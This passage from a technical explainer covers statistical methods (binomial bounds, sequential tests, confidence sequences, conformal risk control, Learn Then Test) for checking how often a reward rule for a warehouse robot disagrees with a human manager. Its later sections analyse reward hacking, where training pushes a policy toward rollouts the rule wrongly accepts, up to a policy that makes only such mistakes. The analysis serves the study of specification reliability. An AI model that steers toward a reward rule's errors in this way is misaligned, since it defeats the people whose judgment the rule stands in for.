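| Disagreements allowed | Verdicts needed to show a rate under 1% | Chance of passing if the rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the rate is 0.1% |
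|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

With a few hundred verdicts, a rule is likely to pass only if its error rate is well below the limit. The test also assumes that the manager's verdicts are recorded correctly, since random recording mistakes would count as errors even for a perfect rule.

If the false acceptance rate is the main concern, the engineers need far fewer verdicts. Only accepted rollouts can be false acceptances, and checking whether the rule accepts a rollout takes no human time. The engineers can run very many rollouts, measure the 20% acceptance rate almost exactly, and show the manager only the rollouts that the rule accepted. A false acceptance rate under 1% of all rollouts corresponds to a wrong share under 5% of the accepted ones. To show this, the engineers need the manager to approve 59 accepted rollouts in a row.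 The refined rule, with a wrong share of exactly 5%, would pass this test about one time in twenty. Measuring false rejections requires a separate sample, because accepted rollouts cannot be false rejections.

### Deciding as the verdicts arrive

A test with a fixed number of verdicts can waste the manager's time, since the first few may already show that a rule is bad. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two possible rates, such as 2%, which the engineers would consider unacceptable, and 0.5%, which they would be happy with. It reassesses the evidence after every verdict and stops once the evidence favours one rate strongly enough.

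The evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a disagreement rate of 2% fits the verdicts than a rate of 0.5%. It starts at zero. Each agreement is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it subtracts ln(0.995/0.98), or about 0.0152. Each disagreement is four times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 4, or about 1.386. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test stops in favour of the lower rate when the total falls to −ln(0.95/0.05), about −2.94, or below, and in favour of the higher rate when it reaches +2.94 or above.

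About 194 straight agreements are enough to reach the lower limit, and each disagreement adds about 91 to the number required. Three disagreements within the first 82 rollouts end the test against the rule. If the true disagreement rate is 0.5%, the test takes roughly 320 verdicts on average, while a fixed-size test with the same two error risks needs more than 500.

A pass means that the rate is probably below 2%, but it doesn't show that the rate is as low as 0.5%. In the range between these rates, called the indifference region, the test can either pass or fail a rule. For example, a rule with a rate of 1% might pass one run of the test and fail the next, and both results would be within the test's specification. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound as long as its users treat this region as the margin of error.

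### Intervals that are too narrow

Most introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution:

D̂ ± 1.96 √(D̂(1 − D̂)/n).

This interval works well for large samples and moderate rates but is unreliable when disagreements are rare. If the sample contains no disagreements, D̂ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even if there are few verdicts. When the manager judges 40 fresh rollouts, a rule with a 2% disagreement rate has a 45% chance of showing no disagreements. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 55% of the time.

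Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is. Several common intervals, including the normal and Wilson score intervals, achieve this probability only on average over all possible rates. That isn't enough for testing a rule whose rate is probably close to zero.

They then checked the default methods in 11 statistical model checkers, tools built to provide formal guarantees. Of the 8 tools that could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, 5 used a sound method, and 3 of those 5 relied on Okamoto's wasteful bound. When the user specifies a precision and the tool calculates the number of runs, only 2 of 10 tools used a sound method. Many of the unsound methods are accurate in easy cases, but users still can't rely on the stated confidence, and the hard cases include rare events such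 as a disagreement between a good rule and its author. Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, MODES, to prefer sound methods by default.

The problem can be worse for specifications that return scores. In one test, a rare path carried a very large reward. A nominal 95% normal interval for the average reward, computed from 500 runs, contained the true value only about 39% of the time because most samples of 500 missed the rare path. If there is no limit on how large a score can be, no general method can guarantee an interval for the average, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could still dominate the average.

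When the engineers know that scores lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with a margin of error proportional to b − a. For a fixed number of samples, Budde and colleagues recommend an interval based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole distribution of scores at once. This interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. The engineers could use it to bound the average gap between a reward function's score and the manager's.

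### Looking at the results early

A sound interval loses its guarantee if people keep checking it and stop when they like the result. Suppose the engineers plan for 299 verdicts with no disagreements but see one. They extend the sample to 473, where one disagreement is allowed. If they see a second, they extend it to 628. Each row of the table has a 5% risk of passing a rule whose true disagreement rate is exactly 1%, but moving from row to row gives such a rule three chances to pass, which raises the combined risk to 9.3%.

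Each further extension of the sample raises the chance of error more. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) apply the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from their true value. They show that if someone checks a standard fixed-sample interval after every observation, the interval will, with probability one, eventually exclude the truth, and stopping at that point gives a wrong answer. They also found that most earlier work on checking Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning, had allowed the full error probability at every check, which invalidated the proofs of correctness.

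A confidence sequence solves this. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each verdict, such that

P(D lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

With this probability, all the intervals are correct at once, so the engineers can check the results whenever they want and stop for any reason, including a favourable result or lack of time.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to treat the test as a series of bets. Someone starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the disagreement rate is at least 1%. Each agreement multiplies the money by 0.9975/0.99, or about 1.0076, and each disagreement divides it by four. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

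0.99 × (0.9975/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.25 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the bet loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that money in a fair or losing game has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. If it does reach 20, the engineers can reject the hypothesis and conclude that the rate is under 1%.

The money reaches 20 after 397 straight agreements, and each disagreement adds about 184 to the number of agreements needed. The fixed test needs 98 fewer verdicts, but it can't continue after a disagreement. The multipliers are based on a guess that the true rate is 0.25%. A bad guess makes the test slower but doesn't change the 5% risk. The confidence sequence comes from making a bet of this kind against every possible rate and keeping the rates that haven't yet been rejected.

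Kueffner and colleagues adapted several constructions, including betting-based ones and versions of the Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals. Their program needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. That reduction is not a reason to expect a similar one when counting disagreements, because it was measured on programs that estimate an environment's transition probabilities and came partly from other improvements to the algorithm.

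### Testing again after each refinement

So far the rule has stayed fixed while the verdicts came in. In practice, when the manager finds a disagreement, the engineers will want to use it to improve the rule. If they amend the rule until it matches all 299 test verdicts, those verdicts have become fitting examples. With a million candidate rules, the finite-class bound that gave 42% for 40 examples gives 5.6% for 299, so the engineers no longer have evidence for a disagreement rate under 1%.

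The safest remedy is to draw new rollouts after every refinement, an idea with a long history in the theory of learning from a teacher. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced a model in which the learner asks two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether an example belongs to the target set. In the warehouse, this means asking the manager to judge one trajectory. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis and asks whether it is correct and, if not, for a counterexample. The manager can't answer an equivalence query, because she would have to compare the formula with her own judgment on every possible trajectory.

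*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) replaces the equivalence query with random tests. The learner draws labelled examples at random and compares each one with the hypothesis. The first disagreement serves as the counterexample, and the learner revises the hypothesis and starts a new round. If a round ends without a disagreement, the learner returns the hypothesis.

Each round carries a risk of accepting a bad rule by luck, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be. Angluin's solution is to let the allowed risk shrink, with δ/2 for round 1, δ/4 for round 2 and δ/2ⁱ for round i. These shares never add up to more than δ. A rule with a disagreement rate above ε survives q random tests with probability below (1 − ε)^q, which leads to a sample size for round i of

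qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first round needs 100 × (3.00 + 0.69), or 369 verdicts. The fifth needs 100 × (3.00 + 3.47), or 647.

D'Argenio and colleagues use a more general version for an unknown number of batches, in which each batch takes a fixed fraction of whatever risk remains. A fraction of one half reproduces Angluin's schedule. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, propose δ/(i(i + 1)) instead, which also adds up to δ but shrinks much more slowly:

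| Round | Verdicts needed, risk δ/2ⁱ | Verdicts needed, risk δ/(i(i + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 369 |
| 2 | 439 | 479 |
| 5 | 647 | 640 |
| 10 | 993 | 770 |
| 20 | 1,686 | 904 |

The slower schedule saves little in a project with five refinements, but much more in programs that refine a hypothesis hundreds of times. On a dataset of animals and their attributes, Yarullin and Obiedkov's learning program used 248,305 queries over 201 rounds with Angluin's schedule, and 45,836 over 137 rounds with their own.

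Failed rounds are usually much shorter than the table suggests, because they end at the first disagreement. A rule with a 2% disagreement rate is rejected after about 50 verdicts on average. If the engineers reject four such rules and the fifth passes, they use roughly 850 verdicts under Angluin's schedule, compared with a maximum of 2,540 for five rounds.

### Reusing the same verdicts

Fresh verdicts take a lot of work to collect, so a safe way to reuse old ones would be useful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) observes that a holdout set becomes less reliable with reuse because its results influence what analysts try next. If those results reveal very little about individual examples, analysts have little opportunity to overfit to the examples.

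Their algorithm, Thresholdout, keeps the analyst from querying the holdout set directly. For each new rule, it calculates the disagreement rate on the fitting examples and on the holdout set. If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the rate on the fitting examples, so the analyst learns only that the two rates are close. If the difference is larger, the rule has probably overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout rate with random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers, and it stops answering once it has given them all.

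The proof relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single example can influence the answers. The number of rules an analyst can test grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them overfit. But to test five rules with at most one overfitting answer, and estimates within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 3.7 million examples. Testing each rule on its own fresh sample with Hoeffding's inequality would take 5,300 verdicts in total. The reusable holdout needs fewer examples than fresh samples only when there are thousands of rules. For 10,000 rules, it needs 8.4 million examples and fresh samples need 26 million, both more than a human judge could label. The theorem gives a sufficient size, so a smaller holdout set may work in practice, but without this guarantee.

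A simpler method from the same work suits the warehouse better. If all the earlier answers fit into k bits, the analyst can have seen at most 2^k different histories, so multiplying the risk by 2^k covers every rule those histories could have led to. The engineers can reduce this multiplier by revealing only whether each rule passed and stopping at the first pass. The history before any round is then always the same string of failures, so testing up to five rules multiplies the risk only by five, as long as the engineers have no other access to the hidden verdicts.

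To show a disagreement rate under 1% with 95% confidence overall, the engineers allow each rule a 1% risk of passing wrongly, which requires a colleague to keep 459 verdicts hidden from them. A rule passes if it agrees with all 459. The engineers never see which rollout caused a failure, so they have to find counterexamples elsewhere. They also have to fix the maximum number of attempts in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if they look at even one failed rollout or the manager hints at what went wrong.

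### What exactly is guaranteed

If a new rule matches the manager's recorded verdict on all 299 fresh, independent rollouts in the one-off test, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the frozen rule differs from the manager's verdict on fewer than 1% of rollouts. This claim applies to rollouts of the base policy in the tested environment, with start states drawn as they were in the test.

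At a 95% confidence level, a rule with a disagreement rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. A rule that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because if a team mostly tests bad rules, most of the rules that pass could be bad.

The 1% limit is also an average over all the base policy's rollouts. If the robot starts equally often from each of ten docks, a rule could be wrong on nearly 10% of the rollouts from one dock and still satisfy the bound. Sending the robot out only from that dock would then raise the disagreement rate to nearly 10%, though neither the rule nor the policy had changed. A new policy can change the mix of rollouts much more. The bound allows a rule to misjudge every rollout in which a wide box hangs over the zone, as long as these make up less than 1% of the base policy's rollouts and the rule makes no other mistakes. The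 robot that carries a wide box along the line on every trip produces only such rollouts, so that rule would misjudge all of them.

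## What do conformal methods guarantee about a specification?

The binomial tests above measure how often a finished rule is wrong. With conformal methods, the engineers first choose the error rate they can tolerate, then use the manager's held-out verdicts to work out how strict the rule has to be. The specification has to give a score, so that the engineers can adjust the threshold.

A temporal-logic formula provides such a score through its robustness margin, which measures how far a trajectory is from getting the opposite verdict. At each step, the margin of "centre outside the zone" is the distance from the robot's centre to the zone's edge, counted as negative inside the zone. "Globally" takes the lowest value over all steps, "finally" takes the highest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. The refined rule accepts a rollout if its margin is above zero. The engineers could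 instead set a stricter threshold, such as 10 cm, or a looser one, such as −5 cm.

### Calibrating on rejected rollouts

Conformal prediction goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes its appeal to rigorous error bounds that require no assumptions about the predictive model and very few about the data. The "split" version uses separate data to build the model and to calibrate it.

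Suppose the engineers want the rule to accept at most 1% of the rollouts the manager would reject. They freeze the formula, run the base policy again and collect verdicts until she has rejected 199 rollouts, which takes about 250 verdicts. These 199 rollouts are the calibration set. Each one needs a nonconformity score, which is higher the more surprising the rollout is given its verdict. A high margin is surprising in a rejected rollout, so the margin can serve as the score.

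The engineers then sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. With n = 199 and α = 0.01, this is the 198th smallest, or the second highest. From now on, the rule accepts only rollouts with a margin above q. The guarantee for the next rejected rollout is

P(S ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α,

where S is its margin. With the threshold at zero, 1.25% of rejected rollouts get through, so q usually ends up slightly above zero.

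The proof assumes that no two of the 200 scores (the 199 calibration scores and the new one) are equal. The new score is then at most q exactly when it is among the lowest 198. The proof uses exchangeability only to show that the new score is equally likely to take each of the 200 ranks, which follows because the scores have the same joint distribution in any order. The chance that the new score is among the lowest 198 is therefore 198/200, or 99%.

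The 40 fitting examples violate the assumption of equal chances because the search program chose the rule to suit them. A trained policy's rollouts violate it too. Weighted conformal methods try to correct for this in the rollouts by using unequal chances.

Conformal prediction normally produces a set of possible answers, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the right one. In the warehouse example, the set includes "reject" for every rollout with a margin of q or less. If the manager gave numerical marks instead of verdicts, the nonconformity score could be the gap between her mark and the specification's score. The same calculation would give an interval around the specification's score that contains her mark with probability at least 1 − α.

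### Controlling the false acceptance rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from coverage to the average of any bounded loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. The false acceptance rate fits this description. For rollout i and threshold λ, let the loss Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if the margin is above λ and the manager rejects the rollout, and 0 otherwise. The calibration set now contains all n judged rollouts, whether she accepted them or not. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

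(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the largest possible loss. It represents the next rollout, which the method counts as a false acceptance because nobody has judged it yet.

With 200 verdicts and α = 0.02, the number of false acceptances plus one must be at most 0.02 × 201 = 4.02, so the engineers can allow 3. They lower the threshold as far as they can without letting a fourth through. With only 40 verdicts, the added 1 alone gives 1/41, or about 2.4%, which is over the limit even with no false acceptances, so the engineers can't accept anything. They need at least 49 verdicts to meet a 2% limit without rejecting everything.

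The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next rollout is at most α. To prove this, suppose the manager had also judged the 201st rollout, and let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which the average of all 201 losses is at most α. The real 201st loss is at most 1, so any threshold that passes the adjusted test also keeps this average at or below α. The chosen threshold is therefore at least λ′, and because the loss never rises with the threshold, the loss at the chosen threshold is no higher than at λ′. Because the rollouts are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average, which is at most α.

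Because the method looks for the lowest permissible threshold, it uses nearly all of the allowance. If the margins vary continuously, the false acceptance rate at the chosen threshold averages 4/201, or 1.99%. At a threshold of zero, the refined rule has a false acceptance rate of 1%, so 200 rollouts contain 3 or fewer false acceptances 86% of the time, and the chosen threshold is then zero or lower. Below zero, the rule also accepts some rollouts in which the centre briefly crossed the line, including a few harmless swerves around a falling pallet. Engineers who don't want to loosen the rule can restrict the search to thresholds of zero and above without losing the guarantee.

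### Why the wrong share needs a different method

A false acceptance rate of 2% may sound low, but if the rule accepts about a fifth of all rollouts, roughly one accepted rollout in ten is wrong. The engineers may therefore prefer to limit the wrong share of accepted rollouts. This share can rise as the threshold rises, because a stricter threshold also removes good rollouts. Suppose that the shortest route runs along the line, and that the robot steers a little wider when it carries a wide box, but not wide enough:

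| Margin required | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 cm | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Above 20 cm | 10% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Above 50 cm | 4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Moving from 0 to 20 cm mostly removes trips with narrow boxes, and the manager approves of those trips. The false acceptance rate falls at every step, but the wrong share rises before it falls.

The loss for a single rollout can also rise with the threshold. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the wrong share as an average loss by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrongly accepted case, 0 to a rightly accepted one, and α to one that the rule doesn't accept. The wrong share is at most α exactly when this average is at most α. When a rising threshold excludes a good rollout, that rollout's loss increases from 0 to α.

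The proof above then fails because it assumes that a higher threshold does no worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses of this kind, the expected loss under the standard method comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. They suggest replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee. This repair is useless for the wrong share of single rollouts, because every replaced loss is at least α. Adding the extra 1 then always pushes the average above α, so the method accepts nothing, however good the rule is.

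### Searching from the strict end

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, change the direction of the search. Their generalized method starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it for as long as the adjusted average loss stays at or below α. It stops at the first failure, even if the average would dip below α again at a looser threshold. They prove that the expected loss on the next case is at most

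α + Kε.

K limits how fast any single loss can change as the threshold moves. The stability term ε is the average distance the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case replaces another. If a single verdict can shift the threshold far, the guarantee is weak.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Prinster and colleagues construct three losses such that, whichever one is held back as the new case, a search using the other two selects the threshold where the held-back loss is highest. This makes the expected loss 1.5α.

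The test used MedLFQA, a set of roughly 4,850 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The method removed claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the share of an answer's remaining claims that were false, or zero if none remained. Across 20 target levels from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives tested, and often many more. One alternative was the repair by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which is more cautious because it takes the worst case separately for every answer.

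The results come from 25 random splits of the data, so they are good evidence that the method works on average. They are weaker evidence about human judgment, because a language model supplied the verdicts. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the experiment. The share of false claims jumps whenever a claim drops out, so no finite K limits how fast it changes.

The method also doesn't carry over directly to the robot's wrong share. At the strictest threshold, every rollout has a loss of α, so the added 1 puts even that threshold over the limit and the search cannot start. MedLFQA avoids this because each answer contains many claims and an empty answer has a loss of zero. The engineers could do something similar by treating each shift of, say, 20 rollouts as one case. For a limit of 5%, they would need at least 19 judged shifts, or 380 rollouts. The result would be an average over shifts,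 and a shift with nothing accepted would count as perfect.

Angelopoulos handles single verdicts by leaving out the added 1. His method takes the lowest threshold at which the plain average loss is at most α, and then accounts for instability in the guarantee. Rank the rollouts by margin, and let J be the largest number of places the threshold moves when any one rollout is left out. The wrong share is then at most

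α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[J] / (n + 1).

With 200 verdicts and a target of 5%, each place the threshold moves weakens the guarantee by almost one percentage point. If it moves by three places on average, the guarantee is only 7.8%. Angelopoulos estimates the instability by resampling the calibration data, but he has not proved that this estimate is reliable. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, he estimated the correction at 0.6 percentage points. The correction raised accuracy on the accepted images from slightly below 90% to slightly above.

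### Learn Then Test

The older method *Learn then Test* (2021) works for a loss of any shape. The engineers list the candidate thresholds before looking at the verdicts. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that its error rate is above α, and they keep the threshold if they reject the hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of independent calibration data, every threshold they keep has an error rate of at most α.

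The p-value for each test is the highest probability of seeing so few errors if the hypothesis were true. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2n(α − R̂)²), where R̂ is the observed error rate and is below α. As in ordinary model checking, this bound is very loose when errors are rare. With 200 verdicts and no false acceptances, it gives a p-value of 0.85 for a 2% limit. The exact binomial p-value is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 0.018, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis in a single test with a 5% risk.

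*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains two corrections for testing many thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test has a risk of 0.25%, and a perfect record must cover 297 verdicts because 200 are no longer enough. In fixed-order testing, the engineers go from the strictest threshold to the loosest, use the full 5% each time and stop at the first failure. This works well for the false acceptance rate. For the wrong share in the table, with a limit of 6%, the procedure should stop at 20 cm and never reach the threshold of zero, even though the wrong share there is within the limit. The Bonferroni correction could find that threshold, given enough verdicts.

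### Three different promises

Conformal risk control and Learn Then Test give different guarantees, so they allow different numbers of false acceptances. For a limit of 2%, conformal risk control allows 3 in 200, while Learn Then Test with exact p-values and a 5% risk allows none. The refined rule, with its threshold at zero, would meet the first condition 86% of the time and the second 13% of the time.

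The guarantee of conformal risk control holds on average over calibration sets. If the engineers repeated the procedure many times with fresh verdicts, the false acceptance rates of the resulting thresholds would average at most 2%. But with 200 verdicts and continuous margins, the true rate exceeds 2% for 43% of calibration sets and exceeds 3% for 15% of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues' results also show this spread. In a tumour-detection task with a target of 10%, the measured loss averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, though part of that variation came from the limited test data.

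With Learn Then Test, the probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to a threshold with risk above the limit is at most δ. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) pursues this kind of guarantee because a bound on the average need not hold for the particular data someone has collected. A team that calibrates one robot once and then relies on it for a year also has good reason to want this guarantee. For a company that calibrates hundreds of robots separately and cares about the total number of errors, a bound on the average may be enough.

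Neither guarantee applies to a single trajectory. The 2% limit, like the binomial bound, applies to an average over the base policy's rollouts, so errors could still occur on nearly every run with a wide box. The engineers can calibrate separately for wide boxes, or for each dock, but each group then needs at least 49 verdicts of its own. They can't calibrate for an individual trajectory, because no two are exactly alike and the manager has never judged the next one. Prinster and colleagues make the same distinction for their own guarantee, which is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy than to deciding on a single action.

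### What a threshold can't fix

If the engineers had fixed the threshold at zero in advance, they could have used the exact binomial bound from ordinary model checking. Three false acceptances in 200 verdicts give a 95% upper limit of 3.8% on the false acceptance rate. If that limit is too high, the engineers have to decide what to do. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold to meet the target, or accepts nothing when no threshold meets it.

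But the formula stays the same, and its margin still measures the position of the robot's centre instead of the box. Requiring a margin of 50 cm rejects most of the rollouts with overhanging boxes, but it also cuts the acceptance rate from 20% to 4%. She would approve most of the rollouts lost this way, and a limit on false acceptances doesn't restrict how many good rollouts are rejected. A formula that tracked the edge of the box could remove the same errors and keep the good rollouts.

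Some errors are unrelated to the margin. For example, a robot whose box falls off halfway can still keep well clear of the zone and park perfectly. In such cases, raising the threshold removes good and bad rollouts at about the same rate, so the share of accepted rollouts that are bad hardly changes. The false acceptance rate falls only because the rule accepts fewer rollouts.

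## Why does training a policy against the specification change its error rate?

The rule accepts only 20% of the base policy's rollouts. The engineers want the robot to succeed far more often, so they train the policy with a reward of 1 for each accepted rollout and 0 for each rejected one. Training makes accepted rollouts more common, including false acceptances, and rejected rollouts rarer, including false rejections.

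More verdicts on the base policy's outputs wouldn't prevent the error rate from changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses reward functions learned from human preferences. Even with unlimited judgments of the base policy's outputs, this learning only finds the function that fits those outputs best. If no available function matches people's preferences exactly, a different one will generally fit the new policy's outputs better.

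### Growth in proportion

Suppose training multiplies the probability of every accepted rollout by one factor and the probability of every rejected rollout by another. Let μ be the share of the trained policy's rollouts that the rule accepts. One accepted rollout in 20 is still wrong, and one rejected rollout in 80 is still good, so

false acceptance rate = 0.05μ,

false rejection rate = 0.0125(1 − μ).

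The false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 1% for the base policy, where μ is 20%. If training raises μ to 100%, the false acceptance rate rises to 5% and the false rejection rate falls to zero. The disagreement rate, which is the sum of the two, therefore rises from 2% to 5%.

Many training algorithms also penalize the policy for moving away from the base policy π₀. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence,

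KL(π‖π₀) = the average of ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over rollouts τ of π,

which is zero when the two policies are identical. The algorithm maximizes the acceptance rate minus β times this divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each rollout's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to control theory, where Kappen and Todorov derived it in 2005 and 2007.

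Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the consequences for accept-or-reject rewards. If the base policy's acceptance rate is A, the ideal solution's acceptance rate is

μ = A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)).

For the robot, A is 0.2. With a penalty of β = 0.2, e^(1/β) is about 148, so μ is 29.7/30.5, or 97.4%, and the false acceptance rate is 4.9%. Other penalties give these results:

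| Penalty β | Rule accepts | False acceptances | False rejections | Divergence from base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 40% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.11 nats |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.47 nats |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 4.9% | 0.03% | 1.45 nats |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 5% | 0% | 1.61 nats |

The last row describes what the engineers would get by running the base policy repeatedly and keeping only the accepted rollouts. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. Of all the policies whose rollouts the rule always accepts, it is the closest to the base policy.

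### The share that stays at 5%

In every row of the table, 5% of the accepted rollouts are wrong. This holds for any training that changes a rollout's probability by a factor w(s) that depends only on its score s. Among the trained policy's rollouts with score s, the share that the manager rejects is

(sum of π₀(τ)w(s) over the rollouts with score s that she rejects) / (sum of π₀(τ)w(s) over all rollouts with score s).

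The factor w(s) is the same in every term, so it cancels and leaves the base policy's share. An error rate measured among rollouts with a given score therefore remains correct after such training, but the overall false acceptance rate does not.

The same cancellation limits what repeated sampling can achieve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. More attempts make a pass more likely but don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it gets.

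With a graded score, the wrong share at each score stays the same, but the overall share can change. In the earlier table of safety margins, the wrong share was 2% for margins up to 20 cm, 11.7% from 20 to 50 cm, and 2.5% above 50 cm. Suppose the reward depends only on these three bands, and the trained robot's accepted rollouts fall into them in the proportions 30%, 50% and 20%. The overall wrong share is then 0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 11.7% + 0.2 × 2.5%, or 6.9%. The engineers can calculate this without new verdicts because a program can measure the margins.

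### Chance, docks and favourite routes

The calculation assumes that training can make any accepted rollout more likely. But the robot controls only its actions, and some successes depend on luck. Suppose that on 38% of rollouts the base policy takes an aisle that forklifts block half the time. When the aisle is clear, the robot succeeds, and both the rule and the manager accept the rollout. On another 1% of rollouts, the robot carries a wide box along the edge of the zone, which the rule always accepts and the manager always rejects. The rule rejects the blocked rollouts and the remaining 61%. It therefore accepts 20% of all rollouts, and 5% of those are wrong, as before.

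Training the robot can't keep forklifts out of the aisle. If the robot's only decision is which route to take, the ideal solution multiplies each route's base probability by e^(p/β), where p is the route's chance of acceptance. With β = 0.2, the route along the edge goes from 1% of rollouts to 22%, and 39% of accepted rollouts are wrong. With no penalty, the robot would always take the edge. The effect reverses if the wrong acceptances depend on luck instead.

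Having several start states causes a similar problem, because training doesn't change how often the robot starts from each dock. Suppose it starts equally often from a near dock and a far one. The rule accepts 36% of rollouts from the near dock and 4% from the far dock, and 1% of all rollouts from each dock are false acceptances. The share of accepted rollouts that are wrong is therefore 2.8% for the near dock and 25% for the far one. If training raises acceptance to 100% at both docks and leaves these shares unchanged, the false acceptance rate is their average, about 14%. To predict this from base-policy verdicts, the engineers have to measure the share separately for each dock.

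Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming tasks. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy tasks within a few tries and the remaining tasks were more prone to false passes. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports more false positives on harder mathematics benchmarks.

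Real training can also favour some accepted rollouts over others with the same reward. Without a KL penalty, any policy whose rollouts the rule always accepts gets the maximum reward, so a robot that repeats one accepted route does as well as one that varies its routes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes policies towards such repetition, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this.

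Even with a penalty, the policy may be unable to represent the ideal solution. Dymetman trained a toy model that generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepted a sequence if its first and last symbols matched, but the model chose the last symbol based only on the middle one. With β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of those three. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six acceptable sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two.

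If the robot settled on one accepted route in this way, its wrong share could end up at 0% or 100%. Which route it settles on can also depend on how common each route already is, not just on chance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which training adjusts a separate weight for each output. An output's weight grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Of two outputs with equal rewards, the more common one therefore grows faster. A single bad route that makes up 1% of the robot's rollouts would grow faster than a hundred different bad routes that together make up 1%.

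### A policy that makes only mistakes

In the worst case, every rollout of the trained policy is a false acceptance, and the policy still earns the full reward of 1. Of such policies, the one closest to the base policy produces only the 1% of rollouts that were wrongly accepted and makes each of them 100 times as likely, so its divergence from the base policy is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. Over a rollout of 100 choices, that averages 0.046 nats per choice, roughly the divergence from changing a 50:50 choice to 65:35.

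The penalty does discourage the policy that makes only mistakes. With β = 0.2, that policy scores 1 − 0.2 × 4.6, or about 0.08, while the untrained robot scores 0.2 and the filtered model scores 0.68. But the filtered model leads that policy by β ln(20), or about 3β, so the lead shrinks as the penalty gets weaker. With β = 0.01, the filtered model scores 0.98 and the policy that makes only mistakes scores 0.95, so imperfect training could easily produce the worse one.

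### How far an error can grow

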